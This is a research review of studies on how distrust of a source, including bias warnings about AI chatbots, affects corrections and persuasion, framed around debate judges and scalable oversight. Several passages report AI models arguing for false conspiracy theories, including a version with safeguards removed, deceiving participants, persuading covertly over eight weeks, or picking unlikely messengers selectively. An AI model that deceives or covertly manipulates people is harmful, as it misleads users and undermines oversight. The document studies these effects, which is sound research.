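How much a correction's effect fades varies a good deal. Three weeks after reading corrections, participants in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2022 experiments still believed the false claims less than the control group had when it first saw them, by more than one standard deviation. But few participants are likely to have kept hearing claims such as "Marmite is made of meat" during those weeks, whereas someone who stops believing a political rumour is likely to hear it again from people they trust.

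People can also keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A reader might agree that faulty wiring did not cause a warehouse fire, then mention the wiring when asked how to prevent the next one.

A correction whose effect lasts only an hour is enough for a debate judge, who gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end. But a fact-checking bot is useful only if its readers remember the correction when they next see the claim. Researchers who wait several weeks to measure belief could also mistake a correction that worked and then faded for one that people never accepted.

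### Changed facts and unchanged attitudes

People often accept a fact without changing the opinion it bears on. Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment measured both on seven-point scales. Reading two studies that found the death penalty reduced crime, rather than two that found it increased crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point among supporters and opponents alike. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but by only 0.23 among opponents.

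Earlier studies Nyhan and Reifler reviewed had mixed results. In one, James Kuklinski and colleagues gave people in Illinois a set of facts about welfare, which had no effect on their opinions of welfare policy. In another, they asked students what share of the national budget went to welfare and what share should, then immediately told them the true figure. This blunter approach changed opinions. Martin Gilens found that facts about crime and foreign aid shifted people's views on those issues, while Sides and Citrin found that telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population barely affected their attitudes to immigration.

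People can reason well about new evidence without changing their attitudes. Someone may oppose the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people, and evidence about deterrence is irrelevant to that objection. A voter who learns that rent control reduces the housing supply may still support it to protect existing tenants.

Because people can change a factual belief without changing the related attitude much, attitudes are a poor measure of whether they accepted the evidence. If an AI convinces opponents of the death penalty that it deters crime, a survey that asks only whether they support the death penalty could find almost no effect. In a debate about deterrence, the relevant measure is the change in factual belief, and on that measure the two sides responded about equally.

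## Corrections from human sources that people distrust

Most experiments on backfire tested whether people accept an unwelcome fact, with little attention to who supplied it. Professional fact-checkers are a good way to test the effect of distrust, because conservatives in the United States trust them much less than liberals do. Conservatives also share more online misinformation, so if people ignored corrections from sources they distrust, fact-checks would fail with the audience that could benefit most.

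### Warning labels from fact-checkers

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises 21 experiments in which Cameron Martel and David Rand tested this on 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false headlines. For a randomly chosen group, most of the false ones carried a warning from fact-checkers. In ten experiments people rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they would be to share them.

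The warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines by 27.6% overall and by 12.9% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. They reduced willingness to share those headlines by 24.6% overall and by 16.7% among the distrustful. The effects on people who trusted fact-checkers must have been larger than the overall figures, which include distrustful people. Distrustful people therefore discounted the warnings heavily but were still partly persuaded by them.

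The warnings appeared only on false headlines, so believing them was always the right response. The experiments therefore cannot show whether distrustful people would be better at rejecting a mistaken warning. Testing that would require putting some warnings on true headlines.

Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might act on warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. Some may think fact-checkers choose claims unfairly but check them competently, so they have no reason to doubt a particular verdict. Some may worry that sharing a post with a warning would hurt their reputation. Republicans may also exaggerate their distrust in surveys to show loyalty to their party. Or a warning may prompt people to reread the headline and notice for themselves that something is wrong. If this last explanation is the main one, a distrusted AI could help people with claims they are able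 to judge, but not with the harder questions where AI is most needed for oversight.

### Measured and assigned distrust

Martel and Rand measured people's trust in fact-checkers but did not try to change it. In their preliminary study of 1,000 people, those further to the political right distrusted fact-checkers more. The gap between the parties was also wider among people who knew more about the news, thought more analytically and had better web skills. Any of these differences could explain some of the weaker response among distrustful people.

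A difference in prior beliefs could also make warnings seem to work less well on people who distrust fact-checkers, even if distrust itself has no effect. This would happen if those people tend to believe the false headlines more firmly. Suppose two readers trust a warning equally, and it halves the odds each gives to a headline being true. If one was 50% confident in the headline and the other 90%, the first drops to 33%, a fall of a third, and the second to 82%, a fall of about a tenth.

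To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers have to assign it at random, usually by varying the source label. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a comparison by Yaqub and colleagues in which warnings from fact-checkers were more effective at deterring people from sharing false stories than warnings from news media, the public or an AI. But the paper describes the evidence on sources as mixed.

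Distrust assigned in an experiment is also shallower than distrust people already hold. A participant who has just learned that a speaker has a conflict of interest has not spent years hearing that everyone in the speaker's profession is corrupt. Studies that measure existing distrust are therefore better for predicting how a sceptical group will respond to a correction, although assigning distrust is a better way to test whether earning that group's trust would help.

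### Trustworthiness and expertise

Psychologists have often manipulated whether participants distrust the source of a correction in experiments on the continued influence effect. In these experiments, participants read a news report containing a claim that someone later retracts, then answer questions that measure how much they still rely on the claim.

In a 2013 study by Guillory and Geraci, a report said that a politician had been seen taking a bribe, and a later statement retracted this. The retraction worked better when it came from a more credible source. Guillory and Geraci then varied trustworthiness and expertise separately, and found that only trustworthiness mattered. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) question the test of expertise. The supposed experts included the politician and the politician's campaign manager, while the wife of a political rival counted as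 inexpert. These people differed more in how close they were to the events than in skill or training, and all had a stake in the answer.

Ecker and Antonio wrote new reports in which expertise meant relevant knowledge. In one, fish die in a river and early reports blame pollution from a mine. A named person then says the mine caused no contamination. The speakers they considered included a biologist from the water department and a mine employee. The table shows how much participants relied on the original claim, on a scale from 0 to 10, in experiments with 53 and 68 students.

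| Source of the retraction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 | 4.93 |
| Untrustworthy, not expert | 5.04 | – |
| Untrustworthy, expert | 5.19 | 5.88 |
| Trustworthy, not expert | 4.37 | – |
| Trustworthy, expert | 4.33 | – |
| Highest on both | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Report never made the claim | – | 3.13 |

In the first experiment, retractions from trustworthy sources lowered reliance on the claim by almost a point, while those from untrustworthy sources had no detectable effect. Expertise made no difference, even though participants thought the sources differed more in expertise than in trustworthiness.

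Bayesian reasoning supports only half of this pattern. Participants were right to ignore an expert who would deny contamination whether or not it happened. But expertise should matter when the source is honest, because an honest person can't explain what killed the fish without knowing it. Yet participants gave almost the same answers after hearing from trustworthy experts as they did after hearing from trustworthy non-experts.

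An earlier study by Guillory and Geraci suggests why people focus on motive. When asked why a retraction had appeared, most participants thought it corrected an honest mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up and relied more on the original claim.

The second experiment did not replicate the result. Neither retraction reduced reliance on the claim, and the one from the untrustworthy source seemed to increase it by almost a point. That could be a backfire effect, but the increase was of borderline statistical significance and the sample was small. Participants in this experiment rated the credibility of every message as they read it, and Ecker and Antonio speculate that this made them sceptical of retractions in general.

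*Vaccination against misinformation* found that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones at reducing reliance on false claims. Ecker and Antonio also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that the credibility of the person making a retraction had no significant effect, while the credibility of the original source did. This may be because readers often pay little attention to sources. In a 2017 study by van Boekel and colleagues, credibility affected how people processed a correction only when they were instructed to consider it.

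The retractions in Ecker and Antonio's experiments were denials without supporting arguments, so participants' trust in the source should have mattered more than it would for evidence they could check.

### Arguments against a party leader's position

People often hear political arguments that they know contradict their own party leader's position. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand studied this in September 2021 with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), participants saw their leader's position on an issue, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. Each participant gave opinions on five of 24 issues.

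In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that waterboarding and similar techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The argument shifted their opinions by a similar amount whether or not they also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. The same pattern held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results.

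The leaders' positions influenced people separately from the arguments. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand and Tappin describe participants as combining two pieces of evidence. If an argument moves a voter 0.3 points towards a policy and learning the leader's position moves the voter 0.5 points away, the voter ends up 0.2 points further from the policy than before. Someone who measured only the total change might call this backfire, even though the argument had its full effect.

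The leaders' positions came without the supporting arguments that partisan media normally supply, so party loyalty may be harder to overcome outside the experiment. But *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy. Encouraging them to think harder did not have this effect.

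### When people feel hostile

In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) tested whether anger at the other party makes people resist evidence. Both experiments concerned the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. In the first, 1,514 Americans read evidence that the law was speeding up the growth of health costs, evidence that it was slowing that growth, or an unrelated message. Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views towards the evidence, whether it was strong or weak and whether or not it suited their party.

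The second experiment, with 4,506 people, varied hostility in two ways. Before reading the evidence, some participants wrote about what they disliked about their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The evidence was either polite or included insults. One version in favour of the law called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

| Average shift towards the evidence, in percentage points | Calm setting | Hostile settings |
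|---|---|---|
| Evidence that suited the reader's party | 4 | 7 |
| Evidence that did not | 6 | 3 |

The calm setting combined criticism of one's own party with a polite message, and the other three combinations were the hostile settings. Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence but did not reverse it. It also strengthened the effect of welcome evidence, so Democrats and Republicans disagreed more after reading the same information than if they had read none.

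Readers could have good reasons to discount the insulting messages, because someone who calls opponents idiots may also choose evidence unfairly. But that can't explain the effect of the writing task, which changed the reader's mood but not the message. Polite evidence for the law raised Republicans' support by six points if they had just criticised their own party, and had no effect if they had just criticised the Democrats. This is unusually direct evidence of motivated reasoning, since the two groups differed only by chance before the task.

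Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose another way to detect it. Under Bayes' rule, people should reach the same final belief whatever order they receive information in. If an argument is less persuasive when people see an endorsement from the other party before it rather than after, the endorsement has probably changed how willing they were to consider the argument.

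### Why the experiments disagree

Tappin and colleagues found no loss of persuasion, Kim found that unwelcome evidence lost half its effect, and Ecker and Antonio's first experiment found that an untrustworthy source's denial had almost no effect. These experiments varied different things. In Tappin and colleagues' work, people could learn something about the issue from a leader's position, but it gave them no reason to doubt the person making the opposing argument. Kim's writing task made people hostile towards a whole party. Ecker and Antonio gave people a specific reason to think the speaker might lie, and no argument that could persuade them despite their distrust.

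When a judge distrusts an AI, the effect on its arguments may depend on the reason for the distrust. The arguments may lose little persuasive force if the judge merely knows that the AI disagrees with the judge's party, but much more if a heated exchange has made the judge angry. A judge who believes that the AI's developer has told it to lie may give its unsupported statements no weight.

### Corrections from an unlikely source

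Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, used the "death panels" rumour about the Affordable Care Act to test whether a correction is more persuasive when it comes from someone arguing against their own side. According to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, 1,701 Americans took part in the first experiment in May 2010. A control group read nothing. Others read a news story that repeated the rumour, either by itself or with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. Two further versions added a denial, one from a Republican senator, John Isakson, and one from a Democratic representative, Earl Blumenauer.

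Participants then said whether the law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with officials. In the control group, 50% rejected this claim, compared with 45% of those who read only the rumour and 58% of those who also read the Republican's denial. All three corrections led more people to reject the claim than the rumour alone did, but the differences among the corrections were not statistically significant.

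Berinsky's case for unlikely sources comes from the 55% of participants who passed two attention tests. Among them, the Republican's denial was the most effective correction, and it appeared to work best on both Democrats and Republicans. If people were following their own side, Democrats should have responded more to the Democrat. But the Republican's advantage over the Democrat in this group could have been due to chance (p = 0.147). Isakson had also helped draft the provisions behind the rumour, so his denial went against his party's interest but not clearly against his own.

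The benefit had faded about a week later, when Berinsky questioned attentive participants again. The share rejecting the rumour had fallen by about ten points among those who had read the Republican's denial, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) tested an unlikely messenger for vaccines in a real advertising campaign. In October 2021, $100,000 of YouTube advertisements showed millions of Americans a 27-second video of Trump speaking favourably about COVID-19 vaccines on Fox News. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 in the average county that received the advertisements, or about 104,000 in total. The campaign would therefore have cost about a dollar per extra vaccination. However, if the advertisements had no effect, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance about one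 time in ten.

### Who should deliver a correction

The evidence weakly favours having a correction come from someone the audience considers honest rather than someone with better credentials, especially when the correction is short and gives no reasons. Where possible, the audience should also expect that person to say the opposite. An AI can quote such a person, for example a Republican senator, and a reader who distrusts the AI can check the quotation.

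An AI can abuse this advice. Most large parties contain someone who disagrees with the party line, so an AI that searches for an unlikely source will often find one whether or not the claim is true. A reader should give less weight to a Republican whom an AI picked from hundreds than to one they happened to hear. Choosing the messenger is another way of selecting evidence, so the reader needs to know what other Republicans said.

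UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes a working paper in which Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton found that people mostly kept their political beliefs even when trusted sources contradicted them, despite saying they would change their minds.

Distrusted sources can also earn trust. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first favoured information from their own side, but after receiving outside feedback they learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. This suggests that an AI could start with questions whose answers people can verify. But correct answers to those questions are weaker evidence that the AI is reliable on questions nobody can check, where a biased AI could mislead more easily.

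### People who never see the correction

All of these survey experiments showed participants the correction. Outside such experiments, people can avoid sources they distrust, and Kim explicitly excludes this avoidance from the study's conclusions. In Martel and Rand's preliminary study, people's trust in fact-checkers predicted whether they chose to see warning labels.

Distrustful people avoiding the labels could matter more than their discounting them. If only four in ten distrustful people kept the labels switched on, and the labels reduced belief by 12.9% among those who did, the average reduction across the group would be about 5%. The real figure could be lower, because the people who kept the labels on would probably be the least distrustful.

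A debate judge, like a participant in an experiment, has agreed to read both sides, so the main concern is that the judge will discount arguments from an AI they distrust. Users of a public fact-checking bot can also ignore its replies or consult a different bot.

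## Experiments that tell people a chatbot is biased against them

Unlike a warning label or a news story, a chatbot can answer a sceptic's objections one at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a language model argue against it with evidence tailored to that belief. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations reduced belief substantially and durably.

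People who distrusted AI changed their minds less, as Orchinik and Rand (2026) note in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. But these people may differ from others in many ways besides their distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) therefore created distrust by randomly assigning Americans different warnings about ChatGPT. ChatGPT then tried to correct a belief each person held about the economy.

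### Six misconceptions and four groups

The survey ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026. On each of six topics, participants chose between a common misconception and the consensus view among academic economists. They then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Topic | Misconception | Economists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | In hard times the government should cut spending, as a household does | Deficits are a tool for managing the economy and not necessarily a problem |
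| Rent control | It improves the amount and quality of affordable housing | It makes them worse |
| Immigration | Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen | Immigration expands the economy and can create jobs for citizens |
| Trade deficits | They are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave | They can mean cheaper goods and more investment |
| Tax cuts | They pay for themselves through growth | The extra growth is usually too small |
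| Buying American | It makes the country wealthier | If the goods cost more, people get less for their money |

Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose one of these at random for each person to discuss. The final sample of 2,144 people fell into four groups, and an early version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, reproduces what each group read:

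- **No warning.** Participants saw only a waiting screen.
- **Undirected warning.** Participants read that ChatGPT learns from diverse material and that its developers try to reduce bias, though some limitations remain. They should treat its answers as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues.
- **Light warning.** Republicans read that systems like ChatGPT often learn from a lot of left-leaning material, which could lead to "subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read the reverse, with cable news and X among the sources.
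- **Heavy warning.** Participants read a firmer version of the light warning, with added details about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party, and they saw him with Trump.

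Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1. The model's instructions were to persuade the person of the economists' view without inventing evidence. The instructions were the same for every group and did not mention the warnings.

### How much persuasion the warnings cost

| Group | Average fall in agreement with the misconception | Loss compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
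| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Undirected warning | 1.17 | 2% |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% is the difference between the heavy-warning group and the unwarned group, 0.34 points, divided by the 1.20 points that unwarned people moved. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. People who had just read that the chatbot was biased against their party therefore still moved toward its position, on average about 72% as far as people who had read no warning.

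The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who began by agreeing strongly with the misconception, 34.4% of those who got no warning ended by dropping it entirely or choosing the economists' statement. With the heavy warning, 22.1% did, a drop of 12 percentage points, or 36%. A complete reversal takes a large shift, so losing a few tenths of a point can leave someone just short of it. Because a debate judge has to pick one answer, the drop in reversals is a better guide than the average to how many verdicts distrust might change.

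The loss of 28% falls between the results of two earlier experiments with human sources. Tappin and colleagues found that learning a party leader's opposing position did not weaken an argument, while Kim found that hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that the loss was larger in Kim's experiment because it combined two kinds of hostility and gave people less information.

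### Warned people argued more

A warning might make people put less effort into the conversation, dismiss the chatbot's evidence, or argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured effort by counting the words participants wrote. To measure the other two, they had GPT-5-mini read pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each of the 2,010 usable transcripts was compared with others about 60 times on each trait.

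A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then converted these results into a score for each person, much as chess ratings convert wins and losses. If one participant has a score of *a* and another a score of *b*, the probability that the model picks the first as more argumentative is:

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

People who read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than people who read no warning. There was little sign that they were more dismissive, but the dismissiveness score is less reliable because so few participants were dismissive.

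DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning best explains this pattern, because loyalty to a party would lead people to look for counterarguments. But people who were judging the evidence carefully could have produced the same pattern. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to count a demand for justification as argumentative, and anyone who suspects that a source is biased has good reason to demand justification. It is also unclear whether arguing stopped people from changing their minds or people who remained unconvinced simply had more to argue about.

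Either way, the result is better for oversight than if people had stopped reading, because a judge who objects has at least engaged with the argument, and the AI can reply.

### Other explanations for the loss

The heavy warning described Altman's politics as well as the chatbot's supposed bias, so some participants may have been reacting to Altman rather than the chatbot. But the light warning, which did not mention him, produced a loss of 0.27 points, compared with 0.34 for the heavy warning, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Distrust of Altman therefore seems to have added little.

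How well people absorbed the warnings matters more. Between 76% and 80% of participants could later identify which bias, if any, they had read about. If the heavy warning affected only the roughly 78% of people who took it in, the loss among them was about 36%.

The experiment also lacked a control group that didn't discuss the misconception. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a false statement, so regression to the mean could account for some of the fall in every group. This may not matter much, because earlier experiments found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else, according to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). But if 0.20 points of the fall in each group would have happened anyway, the chatbot's effect without a warning would have been 1.00 point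 instead of 1.20, and its effect after the heavy warning would have been 0.66, or 34% smaller.

The warnings did not work significantly better on strong partisans or on people who particularly disliked the other party. Motivated reasoning predicts that they would, but these comparisons involve smaller groups. Among people who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. But the warnings raised suspicion in both parties, and how much they reduced persuasion did not differ significantly between the two.

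Bayesian reasoning leads to a different prediction, which also seems to fail. A left-leaning chatbot that argues against rent control is arguing against its own side, so a Republican who supports rent control should find it more convincing after learning that it leans left, just as a denial is more convincing from an unlikely source. But the warnings still reduced persuasion after DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether a misconception fitted the participant's party. People seem to have become more suspicious in general, without working out which way the bias would push the chatbot's answer to a given question. They may not have known which party the economists' answer favoured.

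The conversation was also short, at three rounds, and participants rated their beliefs again immediately afterwards. A longer exchange might shrink the loss by letting the chatbot answer more of a suspicious person's extra objections, or the repeated arguments might make people angrier and increase it. The heavy warning also made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so outside an experiment they might avoid the next conversation altogether.

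Finally, the accusation came from the researchers, who had no obvious reason to side with either party. A voter might give less weight to the same accusation from a politician, or more if they admire that politician.

### Labels that only identify the speaker as an AI

DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants all knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Other experiments have varied whether people believe the speaker is an AI, without suggesting that it takes a side.

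Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 506 people against a conspiracy theory and with 449 people against some other belief that experts reject. They introduced the speaker as either an AI or an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

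Some participants did not accept the expert label. At the end, 45% of the expert-label group wrote comments showing they thought they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model that ignored label and tone by about 518,000 to one. Even a ratio this large does not rule out a small effect of the label alone, because the rival model had six extra terms for the label, the tone and their combinations, and the calculation penalises a model for each term that does not improve its predictions.

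*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages instead of conversations. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some were labelled as the work of an expert AI, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some named no author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the increase.

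Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The lower end would be a loss of about 18% of the average effect, so an AI label probably reduces persuasion by less than the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. The comparison with the human expert is less precise, with an interval that includes a loss of up to 30%. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues that had not become partisan, so readers had little reason to wonder whose side the author was on.

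An expert label did help in *Artificial Influence?* by Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025). They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, and had them talk to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow participant who disagreed with them. All three versions made participants less certain of their belief, and 29% switched to the accurate one. The supposed expert was significantly more persuasive than the fellow participant, but ChatGPT was not significantly more persuasive than the fellow participant. People who considered AI especially objective or knowledgeable were not significantly more persuaded by it.

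In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), Goel reports exceptions on two topics, the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. On both, the false belief is more common among Republicans. Goel also warns that chatbots could become less persuasive if the public trusts them less. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues similarly conclude that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

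### Why "it is an AI" differs from "it is against you"

People told that a speaker is an AI may trust it more because they expect it to know a great deal and take no side, but less because they expect it to make mistakes. These expectations can cancel out, which would explain why the label often has no overall effect. But a warning that the AI is biased against them gives people only reasons to distrust it.

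The two messages also suggest different kinds of error. An AI label suggests honest mistakes, while a warning that the chatbot is hostile suggests that it would push its claim whatever the facts. That gives people more reason to discount the claim.

The undirected warning may have had so little effect because it mentioned limitations but also reassured people that developers were trying to make the system balanced. Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning that encouraged much more suspicion, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. They then talked about politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which usually argued against their opinion.

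The warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 59%. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference. Telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them may therefore be enough, whether or not it favors the other party.

The 48% figure depends on the averaging method. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and then combined the percentages. When they combined the effects in points, the warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. That is a reduction of roughly a quarter, which is close to DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but the comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

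In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more open to persuasion, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes similar experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing political message if they thought an AI had sent it.

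An AI label can therefore make people less likely to challenge the AI's argument, because they see no point in arguing back, while a warning that the AI is biased against them can make them look for flaws.

### General distrust and distrust of a particular message

Discrediting AI in general may do little to reduce the influence of the specific messages people read. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Some participants received information designed to lower their trust in AI-generated content, then read a misleading article written by an AI. The information lowered their general trust in such content but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer that AI content may be misleading did not help either.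 Correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the earlier information eliminated it.

Orchinik and Rand found the reverse. Their warnings greatly reduced persuasion but lowered trust in generative AI by less than one point out of 100, a change that could be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, less than half its effect on belief in the misconception.

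The difference may come from how easily people could apply the warning. Someone who has just read that a chatbot may push one side can watch for that in the conversation. Spearing and colleagues' participants had only a general reason to distrust AI, and nothing in the article showed them where it was wrong. A survey that finds declining trust in AI also does not measure how much people will discount an AI's next argument.

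### Whether distrust improves discernment

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued for the economists' consensus, so anyone who resisted it counted as a failure of persuasion, even if they would have resisted a bad argument just as firmly. If the chatbot had also argued for the misconceptions with people who rejected them, the same warning might have prevented some errors. The experiment shows how much distrust reduces persuasion when the AI is right, but it doesn't test whether people who distrust the AI can tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

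Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The experiments did not assign any participants to distrust the chatbot. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

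| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot could mislead people about as effectively as it could inform them. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also both raised and lowered people's belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

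People who trusted AI more moved further both towards a false theory and away from it. Distrust may therefore reduce the influence of good and bad arguments alike. If a warning cut both effects in the first row of the table by 28%, people would move 9.8 points towards a false theory and 8.7 points away from it. They would be harder to mislead and harder to correct, but no better at telling which chatbot was right. This is only an illustration, because Costello and colleagues measured people's trust and did not try to change it.

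Perceived hostility is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is misleading. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted their conspiracy theory as less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. These ratings may depend on the model, though. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the chatbot ignored its instructions, overall ratings were slightly higher for the chatbots that argued against the theories.

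Participants could also accept an AI's evidence just after learning that an AI had deceived them. In the first experiment, the researchers revealed the deception to people who had heard the case for a theory, and a second copy of the model corrected the first copy's false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The researchers' admission probably caused some of the drop, but it did not make people reject all of the model's corrections.

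*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of discernment, in which people could learn distrust from experience. In the first experiment, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right half the time.

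| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its answer to the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

A bad record made the model less persuasive, but most students still followed it after it had been wrong all four times. For this last discussion, the researchers had picked the answer each student was least sure of, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

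Distrust did not make the students better at telling true advice from false. Across the three groups, they adopted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Measured by the change in students' confidence, true advice had less of an advantage over false advice when the model had always been wrong than when it had always been right. The groups were small, so this last result is tentative.

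The students noticed which models were unreliable but could not tell why. Those whose model had always been wrong thought it about as likely that it was making mistakes as that someone had told it to mislead them. In further experiments without feedback, people did not become less willing to follow an unhelpful model. A model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Judges in scalable oversight usually lack this feedback too.

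### Open and covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion by AI in a study of 3,160 people. Covert persuasion might seem more dangerous because people can't discount a bias they don't know about. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

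The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. People can therefore change their minds even when a chatbot is plainly arguing against them.

This does not mean that revealing an AI's aim makes it more persuasive, because the open conversation concentrated on the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise it. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments and tell only one what the AI was trying to do. Orchinik and Rand's experiments come close to this, and in them disclosure reduced persuasion.

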